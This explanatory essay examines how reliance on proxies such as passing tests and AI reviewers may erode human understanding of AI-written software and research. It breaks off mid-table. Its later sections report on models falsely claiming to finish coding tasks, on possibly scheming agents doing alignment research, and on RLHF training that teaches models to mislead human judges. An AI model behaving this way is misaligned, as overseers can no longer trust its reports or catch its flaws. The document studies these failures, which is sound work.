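# The feedback loop between reliance on proxies and declining human understanding

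## What the loop is and what it claims

People who cannot follow how a system works can still judge it by a proxy, such as a test score, an approval rate or another machine's assessment. The feedback loop between reliance on proxies and declining human understanding is the hypothesis that people rely more on proxies as they understand a system less, that these proxies leave out part of what matters, and that relying on them reduces understanding further. Researchers in AI safety, economics and software engineering have each proposed versions of this hypothesis. They have mostly supported it with arguments so far, though some experiments have tested single links in the loop.

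The loop is convenient to observe in software, where AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can write more code than a team can read. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers, later seven, built an internal product over five months while the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote all the code, including the tests. Codex produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 merged changes, or some 670 lines per change. The team averaged 3.5 changes per engineer per day, so each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day to keep up. Engineers could review changes but were not required to, and the team gradually handed almost all reviewing to other AI agents.

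This team wants software that does what its users need and that someone can change next year without breaking it. That is the team's target, meaning what people care about in a system's results. The team can't measure the target directly, so it watches proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the target. The main proxies here are whether the tests pass and whether the reviewing agents approve. Both are automated evaluation, in which a program or an AI model judges results instead of a person. Delegation covers handing a task, or the judging of that task, to a machine or another party, and the team has delegated both.

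Understanding is used here more narrowly than in ordinary speech, to mean the ability to explain how a result came about, predict when it will fail and notice when it is wrong, all without help from the tool being judged. An engineer who can explain the billing code only by asking Codex does not understand it in this sense, however good the explanation. Somebody has to be able to notice when the product does the wrong thing, because tests can still pass when it does, as *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) points out.

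### Why a sensible team picks the proxy

Careful, sensible people could act as the example describes. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, errors are easy to fix later and waiting for a reviewer holds up a lot of work. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a project with low output. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports that participants in a July 2026 focus group on software architecture arrived at a similar rule. One participant would accept things they did not fully understand, as long as they could estimate how far the damage might spread.

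Programmers have also managed without full understanding before. Storey notes that no single developer ever had to understand a whole system, as long as the team together understood enough. Anthropic (2025), another AI developer, interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers about working with AI, and one observed that most programmers lost their deep understanding of how a computer handles memory when they moved to higher-level languages.

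*The Kitchen Loop* (2026), a proposal for codebases that AI develops largely by itself, offers a bolder defence by arguing that nobody needs to read the code if the tests are rigorous enough. But it requires tests that check outcomes against the real state of the world in a way the code's author cannot fake, which rules out relying on tests that an agent writes for its own code. OpenAI's agents do write their own tests, though they also run the product and check how it behaves.

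All of these defences depend on human understanding, because people have to estimate how far the damage could spread and know which outcomes a test should check. Using a proxy makes sense for a team that still has this understanding. The loop hypothesis is that the understanding then declines as the team relies on proxies.

### The claims, and what would count against them

The loop's first claim is that people who understand a system less rely more on proxies to judge it. An engineer who no longer knows how the billing code works cannot tell a good change from a bad one by reading it, so they judge it by whether the tests pass. *The Kitchen Loop* cites research from 2025 that fits this claim. About 69% of professional developers carefully reviewed every change an agent made, but developers on unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead and watched the program's outputs instead of reading the code.

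The claim would be wrong if people who understood less typically became more cautious, because falling understanding would then reduce delegation and the loop would stop at its first step. Some people do become more cautious. Storey lists reluctance to change the code among the signs that a team no longer understands it, and some of Anthropic's engineers preferred to use the company's model in areas they knew well, where they could check its work.

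A further claim is that optimizing for a proxy hides what the proxy misses. This is related to Goodhart's law (a measure tends to become less informative once people or machines optimize for it). OpenAI's agents revise each change until every reviewing agent approves it. Since every change that completes this process is approved, approval no longer separates good changes from bad ones, and the remaining faults are those the reviewers cannot detect. The problem is worse if the author and reviewer are similar models. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because their blind spots overlap.

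To test this, a team could randomly sample changes that passed, have experts read them in full, and repeat this as the agents got better at passing. If the experts found no more hidden faults per change than before, the pressure would not be increasing hidden faults.

The claim that completes the loop is that relying on proxies and delegating the work lowers people's understanding. Storey argues that writing even messy code forces the author to build at least a partial mental model of the system, while accepting finished code does not. Similar worries go back at least to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation", that automating a job removes the practice its human supervisor will need when the machine fails. More recently, Anthropic has called much the same problem the "paradox of supervision".

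*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes one kind of test. Its 35 participants wrote one small program by hand and another with an AI chat tool, then searched both for errors that the experimenters had planted. On average, they found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves, and took 20% less time. The study measured how well people knew a particular program an hour or so after producing it, so it doesn't show a lasting decline. The claim of a lasting decline would fail if engineers who had delegated heavily for months could still find planted errors, unaided, as well as colleagues who had not. A few of Anthropic's engineers would expect that result; one said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning.

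All three claims could be true without producing a spiral, so the loop depends on a fourth claim, that the links reinforce one another and a loss of understanding causes a further loss. The size of the further loss relative to the first is the loop gain, which determines whether successive losses shrink or grow. Suppose the team's most experienced engineer leaves, and the team's understanding drops at once. If the fourth claim is right, the remaining engineers should rely more on tests and AI review, and their understanding should keep declining without any further outside cause. If they study the code and recover instead, something is damping the loop.

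In a feedback loop, reliance on AI would reduce understanding, and reduced understanding would in turn increase reliance. Rising AI use alongside falling understanding would not prove that this is happening, because better models could produce both. OpenAI's team, for example, began with an empty repository and a decision to write nothing by hand, not because it had stopped understanding its code. That decision may have reduced the team's understanding, but it doesn't show that reduced understanding leads to more delegation.

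Some data is hard to reconcile with the fourth claim. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked AI-written changes in public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. If the loop were simply self-reinforcing, the share should have risen. Still, a recorded review is only a proxy for someone having understood the code, and for 40.1% of AI-written changes the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work (the figure for human-written changes was 21.5%). The paper also cites research in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, and it concludes that studies disagree on whether human oversight is eroding at all.

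### Where the idea comes from

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early statement of the loop in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, but that actually preventing crime requires knowing why a policy works. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so progress on easily measured goals outpaces progress on other goals. For a while, people notice when the proxies diverge from what they wanted and correct them. But as the system grows more complex, correcting the proxies becomes "too challenging for human reasoning to solve directly". People then use trial and error for this too, which again pursues something easy to measure.

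OpenAI's team went through a small version of this. Its engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up poor AI-written code, and could not keep up. They then wrote a set of rules and had background agents scan for violations, update quality grades and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. People still wrote the rules, so the case does not go as far as what Christiano describes, but much of the repair work now relies on grades that agents assign.

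In Christiano's passage, human reasoning grows weaker only by comparison with what trial and error can find, so no one has to lose an ability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to governments. AI decisions may become too complex for officials to review meaningfully, and any review that takes place "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". The paper also describes a cycle in human skills that can begin before a machine does any of the work. Firms and individuals expect AI to take over a task, so they stop investing in people who can do it, which makes the takeover more likely.

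Later papers state the loop outright. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) describes professionals who check AI output. The output looks authoritative and work flows smoothly, so managers see the throughput and raise quotas, which leaves the checkers less time for each item. They gradually lose the ability to check in depth, which is the only means of catching the machine's errors. Sarma offers no data for this sequence, and holds that institutions can reverse it by redesigning the work. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, is more pessimistic and expresses the idea in equations. As an institution delegates more decisions, its capacity to contest them shrinks faster, which leads it to delegate still more. Below some threshold of capacity, in this model, recovery becomes infeasible. Sahoo's equations contain no proxy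 that could drift from its target, so they formalize the claims about reliance and people but not the one about measures.

Agarwal and colleagues assembled a version of the loop for software from 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads by practitioners. In this version, a large volume of AI-written code makes reviews shallower. Reviewers then learn less and lack a mental model of the code, so the next review is worse. They present this as a set of hypotheses to test, and their sources are people arguing about code review, some of whom have products to sell.

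### Losing a skill and losing one's grasp of a system

Writers on the loop often conflate two kinds of loss. An engineer may become worse at reading code, or may read as well as ever while the code grows beyond what anyone can understand. The architects in van Heesch and colleagues' focus group separated the two losses into skill degradation and what they called cognitive debt, which means accepting responsibility for parts of a system that one does not fully understand.

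Oertel and colleagues, quoting a working definition from earlier research, describe cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their work requires them to understand. The gap can widen because understanding declines or because the work requires more of it. An engineer who knows 50,000 lines of code well understands all of a 50,000-line product but only 5% of it once it grows to a million lines, even with no loss of skill. Regular practice without AI would help an engineer whose skills had declined, but it would do little about the other 950,000 lines, where the remedy has to be less code, simpler code or slower growth.

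Growing complexity is part of the loop only if reliance causes it. It plausibly does, because a team that does not read its code has less reason to keep it simple. One practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) describes a reinforcing loop with over-complex code that makes systems "progressively harder to reason about". *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) describes a similar spiral, in which using language models adds code and reduces understanding of it at the same time. But systems also grow because customers want more features or regulators add rules, and that growth widens the gap without any loop.

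What holds for a team also holds for a society, which can also stop training new experts. Catalini and colleagues point out that people acquire expertise by doing routine work, so automating entry-level jobs reduces the supply of people who could later check the machines. In that scenario, the senior engineers keep their skills, but nobody has learned to replace them when they retire.

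## Why people who understand less rely more on measures

Someone who takes over a system they did not build and cannot explain still has to decide whether it works. They can spend weeks learning the system or look at its test results. The first claim behind the feedback loop is that people rely more on test results as they understand less.

People may rely on measures because output grows faster than anyone can read it, or because judging a case properly takes more effort than measuring it. People outside a profession may also insist on numbers because they can't follow its reasoning and don't trust it. All of this can happen without anyone understanding less than before, so it takes some care to work out how much of the reliance comes from lost understanding.

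### More output than anyone can read

If a team's output triples and its reviewers' hours stay the same, each line gets a third as much attention, however good the reviewers are. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes this as a race that people may be losing, because the volume of AI-written code grows exponentially and human attention does not necessarily keep up. The speaker calls the region where output has outpaced checking the "oh no zone".

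Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured this squeeze in public AI projects. They collected data from 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organizations, and compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They studied accepted changes, of which there were between 54,000 and 162,000 per quarter. They counted only the reviews and comments that arrived within eight weeks of submission, to treat old and new changes alike.

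They recognized AI-assisted changes by the traces that coding tools leave, such as a signature in the change's description or a branch name that starts with the tool's name. By spring 2026, about 17% of submitted changes carried such a trace. The true share is higher, because many tools leave none. They also set apart 42 "fleet" accounts, which had each merged at least 300 changes in one quarter.

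| | Share with a human review, early 2024 | Share with a human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.44 |
| Fleet accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 |

Projects reviewed about as many of the non-AI changes as before, but reviewers wrote far fewer comments per line. Comments per line fell to 46% of the early-2024 non-AI rate for changes without detected AI use, and to 36% of that same rate for AI-assisted ones, which had no baseline of their own because no AI changes were detectable then. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's submissions rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to about 17,700. Much of the steep drop in reviews for fleet accounts comes from repositories that joined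 the sample later. In repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of fleet changes in June 2026.

Bodkin and colleagues call the decline in comments per line suggestive of reduced attention. That is a fair reading, but much of the decline comes from changes getting longer. The average reviewed non-AI change grew from roughly 370 lines to 600. Comments per line fell by about half, but comments per change fell by only a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1. AI-assisted changes were longer still, at about 770 lines, and also got about 1.1 comments each, so reviewers seem to leave a similar number of comments on a change whatever its length. Excluding the fleet accounts, they wrote around 18,000 comments a month in early 2024 and 37,000 in June 2026, although the later sample also includes more repositories. Based on these totals, reviewers seem to have much more to read rather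 than to be giving up.

There are other reasons for caution. The line counts include generated files and code copied from elsewhere, which nobody would comment on. Automated reviewers may now catch the small mistakes that people used to point out. Comments are also only a proxy for attention, because an expert can read everything and find nothing to say, while a reviewer who doesn't understand the code can still object to a variable name. Since the rate fell for both groups, the data can't isolate an effect of AI authorship. The non-AI group must also contain some AI-written code that left no trace. The study did not test whether any reviewer understood the code. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would test this.

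### Code that nobody reads

Outsiders cannot count review comments inside the leading AI laboratories, so the evidence there is mostly what staff say. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, writes that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and that researchers are losing both "the ability and the will" to make work done by models truly their own. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff have no choice but to ask one copy of Astra, the company's model, to read what another has produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

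The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"* reports another post, in which roon predicted that many developers would soon openly admit they no longer fully understand the code they submit. Roon expected this to cause failures that are harder to debug, but thought people would eventually fix them. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee on days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

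Anthropic also said in August 2026, as Bodkin and colleagues report, that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work and that AI at least collaborates on more than 90%. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. A person can do that without being able to explain the result, so the 26% measures how much work people delegate but not how well they understand it. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, placed the company on the third step of a scale of AI adoption, "pushing toward 4". On the third step, automatic reviews do the routine checking and people handle only exceptions. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents.

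Bodkin and colleagues chose these few statements to support a proposal, and the statements describe different things. When roon writes of having no choice, the most likely reason is the amount of output. Cherny describes a way of working that a company has adopted on purpose. Selsam's remark about ability comes closest to the loop's claim, because it describes researchers as depending on models partly because they lack the ability to do without them. But it is one researcher's impression, and the statement it comes from mainly argues that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

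### When judging costs more than measuring

Even with plenty of time, a worker may find that careful checking is not worth the effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this with one worker, one AI system and one task. The worker chooses d, the probability of delegating the task to the AI, and s, the effort they put into checking the AI's answer, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). If they catch an error, they redo the task themselves.

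Write w for the worker's own success rate and m for the machine's. The chance that the task comes out right is then

p = (1 − d)w + dm + d(1 − m)φ(s)w

The first term covers tasks that the worker does by hand and the second covers tasks that the AI gets right. The last covers tasks where the AI fails, the worker notices, and the worker's own attempt succeeds. The detection function φ(s) gives the probability of noticing an error at effort s. In the main worked example it is

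φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

where α is the worker's checking ability, between 0 and 1. With no effort the worker notices nothing, and each further bit of effort adds less than the one before. A worker with a higher α catches more errors for the same effort. This is close to the part of understanding that consists in noticing when a result is wrong.

In the default setting, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so turning a failure into a success is worth 14 to them. Checking reduces the worker's payoff by s, and doing the task by hand reduces it by 5(1 − β), where β is how efficiently the worker does it.

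For a worker with β = 0.6, doing the task by hand takes 2 units of effort. Delegating saves that effort and lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss of 1.4, so this worker delegates and then chooses how much to check. Catching an error lets them redo the task, for an expected gain of 0.75 × 14 − 2 = 8.5. The AI errs 35% of the time, so certain detection would be worth 0.35 × 8.5 = 2.975 per task. The first bit of checking effort raises the chance of detection at a rate of 2α, so it is worthwhile only if 2α × 2.975 is greater than 1, which requires α to be above about 0.168.

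| Checking ability α | Effort the worker chooses | AI errors caught | Tasks that come out right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 42% | 76% |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 25% | 72% |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 8% | 67% |
| 0.16 | 0 | 0% | 65% |

A less able checker catches fewer errors with the same effort and also chooses to put in less effort. A 60% loss of ability, from 0.50 to 0.20, therefore cuts the errors caught by 80%. A further fall to 0.16 is enough to end checking altogether.

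With α at 0.16, the worker does better by delegating the task (3.1) than by doing it by hand (2.5), so delegating is neither lazy nor mistaken. Their employer, who has more to lose from a failure, gets 4.9 when the worker delegates and would have got 6.9 from manual work.

Huang and colleagues emphasize sudden switches between ways of working, but in this example the effort shrinks smoothly to zero as α approaches the threshold, so the worker gradually moves to unchecked delegation. The switch is sudden if a little checking is nearly useless, as with the detection function 1 − e^(−αs²), which Huang and colleagues try in an extension. With the other values unchanged, a worker with α = 0.42 now checks with maximum effort and one with α = 0.40 does not check at all, and the success rate drops from 74% to 65%. Reviewing unfamiliar code may well be like this, since a reader learns little from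 a quick skim until they have worked out how the parts fit together.

The model also includes a case that goes against the loop. For a worker with β = 0.8, doing the task by hand takes an effort of 1, which is less than the 1.4 that the better success rate is worth. They delegate only if their checking ability, α, is above about 0.35, and go back to doing the work themselves if it falls below that. So weaker checking leads people to delegate less if they can still do the job with little effort, and to delegate blindly if they can't. An engineer asked to maintain a million lines of AI-written code is surely in the second group.

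Losing speed at the work itself is more dangerous for workers who check poorly. When α is 0.10, a worker whose β falls from 0.74 to 0.70 switches directly from manual work to unchecked delegation, because the cost of doing the task by hand rises from 1.3 to 1.5, crossing the threshold of 1.4.

Unchecked delegation depends entirely on a measure of how often the AI succeeds. The basic model assumes that the worker knows this rate correctly, but in practice the figure would come from a benchmark or a track record. If the figure is 70% when the true rate is 65%, everyone with β below 0.86 delegates regardless of how well they check. With the correct figure, the cut-off would be 0.72.

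Huang and colleagues fit the model to data from one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts' diagnosis in about 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone matched it in 14. With help, each case took a third less time. The fitted model implies that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors and would have done better working alone. Differences of two or three cases are weak evidence, and Huang and colleagues present the result only as an illustration. The earlier experiments they cite are more relevant. In those, people relied more heavily on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. This is roughly what one would expect if people rely on a tool when they are least able to judge it.

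### Numbers for people who cannot follow the experts

In the model, the worker decides how to judge the result, but often someone else decides, who may never have understood the work. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts adopt strict quantitative rules mainly under pressure from outsiders who distrust them, and that secure professions otherwise prefer their own judgment. Victorian actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace an experienced actuary in establishing whether an insurance company was sound. The US Army Corps of Engineers, by contrast, had powerful opponents, including rival agencies, who contested its dams and canals, so it developed increasingly elaborate cost-benefit rules to defend them. Outsiders can compare and dispute numbers without first learning the trade.

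Porter's account complicates the claim that people who understand less rely more on measures, because it attributes that reliance mainly to distrust. Someone who understands less may defer to an expert or a machine and use no measure at all. Most patients, for example, understand little of what their surgeon does and ask for no statistics. People who understand little demand numbers when they also have to justify the decision to others, like a manager who cannot read code but has to answer for a product, or when they suspect the expert of acting out of self-interest.

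Several of these pressures act together in research funding. In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, Müller (2026) draws on almost four decades as an applicant, project coordinator, evaluator and panel member. Panels have to choose between projects before anyone knows what they will find. Müller writes that reviewers with many applications and little time turn to what they can assess quickly, such as whether an application is complete, matches the wording of the call and has clear deliverables. Whether the work is likely to produce important knowledge becomes secondary.

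A shortage of suitable reviewers makes this worse. In a specialized field, the people who know the subject best have often worked with the applicants, so conflict-of-interest rules exclude them, and agencies recruit from neighbouring fields instead. The more specialized the research, the less likely anyone on the panel can judge its substance, and the more the panel depends on the proposal's polish and the partners' prestige. Agencies also face pressure similar to what Porter describes, because they have to justify spending public money on research that may fail. This pushes them towards projects that promise definite results.

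In very large projects, no one can follow what everyone is doing. Thirty partners make 435 possible pairs, and fifty make 1,225. Müller hypothesizes that a consortium with more than about 35 partners is integrated mainly in its documents rather than in practice. The exact number surely depends on how closely the partners' tasks are linked. But an evaluator judging whether such a project is integrated has little evidence except its documents.

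Müller also describes a loop. Because panels reward form, applicants hire professional writers or use AI to improve it. AI also makes proposals quicker to produce. Reviewers, short of time and expertise, rely more on formal signals, which makes professional help even more valuable. His only evidence is one insider's experience. An important difference from the loop in software is that no individual reviewer has to lose any understanding. The panel as a whole knows less about the research because the agency can't recruit the people who know more, and the applicants' behavior completes the loop.

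### Which way the cause runs

Müller's panels support the claim that people who understand a subject less rely more on formal measures. But the feedback loop requires that people rely more on measures as their own understanding declines, and the panels don't show this. Something else, most obviously volume or cost, could be increasing reliance on measures in both software and science.

In Huang and colleagues' model, a better AI can increase reliance and worsen results even when the worker's ability stays the same. With the default AI, which succeeds 65% of the time, a worker with β = 0.8 and a checking ability of only 0.10 does the task by hand. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, working by hand is only five percentage points more successful than delegating. That gain is worth 0.7 to the worker but costs 1, so they delegate without checking, and the share of tasks done correctly falls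 from 75% to 70%.

A shortage of time can have the same effect. In another extension, the worker's total time for doing or checking the task is capped at 0.6. Only people with β of at least 0.88 then have enough time to do the whole task by hand. Some workers who would have avoided the AI now delegate without checking, because they don't have time to do the task themselves and check too poorly for checking to be worthwhile.

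In each of these cases, people stop reading and start going by the overall success rate, so their behaviour looks the same as if they had lost understanding. In the GitHub data, contributors submitted nearly three times as much code as before, so we would expect fewer comments per line even if every reviewer understood the code as well as in 2024. Most of the laboratory statements can also be explained without a loss of understanding, as can the behaviour of Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, which from the start produced more code than its engineers could have read.

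A cleaner test would hold volume, time and tool constant and vary only how well people know the system. A company could give its reviewers changes of equal length, half from parts of the code they maintain and half from parts they have never seen, and record when they read the change and when they rely on the test results. The closest research to this, cited in *The Kitchen Loop*, is on developers who stopped reading the code when a task was unfamiliar. But unfamiliar tasks may also differ in difficulty or stakes, and the developers had not lost an understanding they once had.

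More time would help reduce reliance on measures among reviewers who are only short of time. Reviewers who have lost their understanding may still not go back to reading, because they no longer get enough out of it.

Volume may start a team's reliance on measures, and lost understanding may then add to it. How much it adds depends heavily on how well the team could check the work at first. In the first worked example, a worker whose checking ability falls from 0.50 to 0.46 checks almost as hard as before and still catches 40% of the AI's errors, down from 42%. Another worker, whose ability falls by the same amount from 0.20 to 0.16, goes from checking a little to not checking at all. Below the threshold where checking stops, losing more ability doesn't increase reliance further.

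## How pressure on a measure hides what it misses

A team that relies on test results instead of reading the code loses little as long as good results still mean good code. According to Goodhart's law, test results become a less reliable sign of good code once people or machines work to improve them.

The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart as epistemologist*, a blog post on its origin, describes a measure of the money supply that used to have a fairly stable relationship with prices and economic activity in the UK. When policymakers tried to steer the economy by controlling this measure, the relationship broke down. Goodhart referred to a "statistical regularity", which later writers shortened to "measure". Similar observations in other fields go by names such as "Campbell's law" and the "cobra effect". John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) propose in *Dead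 rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure, lies behind all of them.

Pressure on a measure can make the unmeasured part of the target worse, as when a school cuts music lessons to make time for test practice. It can also make that part harder to see while leaving it as good as before, or better. In both cases, people who rely on the measure end up knowing less about the target, but only the school's pupils are worse off.

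### Selecting by an imperfect score

Suppose a team asks AI agents for a great many versions of a program and keeps those with the best test scores. Scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.8. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, then

quality = 0.8 × score + 0.6 × rest

where "rest" stands for everything the tests miss. It averages zero and has nothing to do with the score.

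| Versions kept | Average score | Average quality | Correlation between score and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Top 1% by score | 2.67 | 2.13 | 0.38 |
| Top one in a million by score | 4.95 | 3.96 | 0.24 |

The scores overstate quality by about half a standard deviation among the top 1% of versions and by a whole standard deviation among the top one in a million. But quality keeps rising as selection gets harder, so the team is right to select as hard as it can. The part that the tests miss is still, on average, as good as in a version picked at random.

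The team loses the ability to tell the finalists apart. Their scores are nearly the same, so most of the remaining differences in quality come from things the tests miss. Engineers who understand the code can read a few finalists and choose between them, but those who don't understand it can only use the scores, which by now carry little information.

This is the mild case because the team only chooses among programs that already exist. The problem gets worse when an agent can change the program to raise the score, because the change may worsen something that the tests don't measure.

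### Taking from what nobody measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this harmful case. A person cares about several quantities, a machine improves only some of them, and a limited resource means that more of one eventually requires less of another. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommender care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The system's value is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure only revenue and engagement, so they tell the machine to maximize those two.

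Suppose the recommender starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the total rise together, so the designers have good reason to be pleased. After the halfway point the proxy keeps rising while the total falls, eventually to well below where it started. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the total eventually falls whichever two quantities the designers choose to measure.

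As long as an unmeasured quantity is above its minimum, the machine can lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on something measured, so if the process settles anywhere, it settles where everything unmeasured is at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off. Their proof assumes that going far enough in any direction either exhausts the resource or makes things bad, and that some unmeasured quantity can fall low enough.

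The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions don't quite capture proxy failure. Lower limits can prevent the harm. In the recommender, no quantity can go below zero, so maximizing the proxy can't leave the total below 14.1. If the recommender had started with 3 of everything, for a total of 12, and with much of its resource unused, the designers would have ended up better off. The theorem also excludes every case with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies clearly fail in such cases too.

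Neth proposes two conditions instead. "Minimal Balance" holds if the best possible outcome includes more than the minimum of something unmeasured. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches the best outcome, but it may still improve on the present one. "Actual Balance" holds if cutting some unmeasured quantity to its minimum would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Maximizing the proxy must then end in harm. The recommender in the table meets this second condition, because without any diversity its total could be at most 17.3, less than the 18.8 it started with.

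Actual Balance seems a reasonable guess about most working institutions. A hospital that cared only about waiting times would surely be worse than the one we have. But Neth's results cover only where the process ends, not how soon it gets there, and an institution may stop long before then.

A proxy can cause harm even when no resource is scarce. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that gives a machine a large reward for reaching an end and a small one for a means to it. If the machine has to wait a very long time after reaching the end, it earns a higher average reward by staying with the means forever. Similarly, a department that gets a little credit for each grant application might keep applying and never do the research.

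Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can avoid the harm by regularly replacing the proxy with whatever matters most at that point, as long as the machine doesn't change things faster than the person can react. Neth objects that this requires knowing how much each quantity matters, and people use a proxy because they can't measure that. His more modest remedy is to stop when things get worse. Somebody still has to notice that they are getting worse, and the ability to notice is part of the understanding that the loop is supposed to erode.

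### Fewer flaws, but harder to find

The two effects can be hard to tell apart when the measure is a reviewer's approval. Suppose an AI system has 16 obvious flaws and 4 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 80% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones, and the developers train away every flaw the reviewers catch.

| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Total | Share that reviewers would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
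| At the start | 16 | 4 | 20 | 68% |
| After one round | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 0.64 | 2.56 | 3.2 | 32% |

The system is much better after two rounds, and even the subtle flaws have become rarer. But the reviewers, who are as skilled as before, now miss two thirds of the remaining flaws. A third review would catch about one flaw. If the developers assumed that reviewers still catch 68%, they would conclude that about half a flaw remained, when the true number would be 2.2.

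The example assumes that training removes a flaw without replacing it with another. But a system that learns from reviewers' verdicts might learn to make some of the same mistakes less visibly. Reviewers catch 13.6 flaws in the first round, only 0.8 of them subtle. If more than about 6% of the caught flaws came back in a subtle form, the system would end the round with more subtle flaws than it started with. If a quarter came back, it would have 6.6 subtle flaws instead of 4, although the total would still have halved. The reviewers couldn't tell from their own results how many flaws had come back, because they would miss most of the subtle ones.

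In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps researchers estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goal. Bowkis and colleagues expect these estimates to be too reassuring, even assuming that the agents are not sabotaging anything.

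One of their reasons is that much of this research involves judgments that people get systematically wrong, such as what a laboratory test of honesty implies about real-world behaviour. Training agents to win reviewers' approval would leave mostly the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, and reviewers don't know to look for these.

The agents also tend to make the same errors, because they have the same training and often the same weights (the numbers a model learns). Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all find a new model safe but depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave. If each paper independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is 10%. Confidence in the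 overall conclusion can therefore be far too high even if nobody made a mistake in any single paper.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has these problems too. Science usually recovers because later experiments expose earlier errors, but they argue that alignment research can't count on this, since one overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system. They ran no experiment, but they cite evidence that models misreport their work. GPT-5.5, for example, falsely reported completing impossible coding tasks 29% of the time. This shows that models make such errors, but not that the errors are concentrated where reviewers miss them.

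*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for ten failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. But its evaluations are also proxies for how models behave in use. The study checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so it can't rule out that the fixes harmed something else, as happened with the recommender.

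### Training on people's approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to observe the harmful effect directly. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a "reward model" to predict people's ratings and then train a language model to score well with it. The researchers asked people to judge answers a model gave before and after this training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The 35 people who judged the story answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten.

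| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
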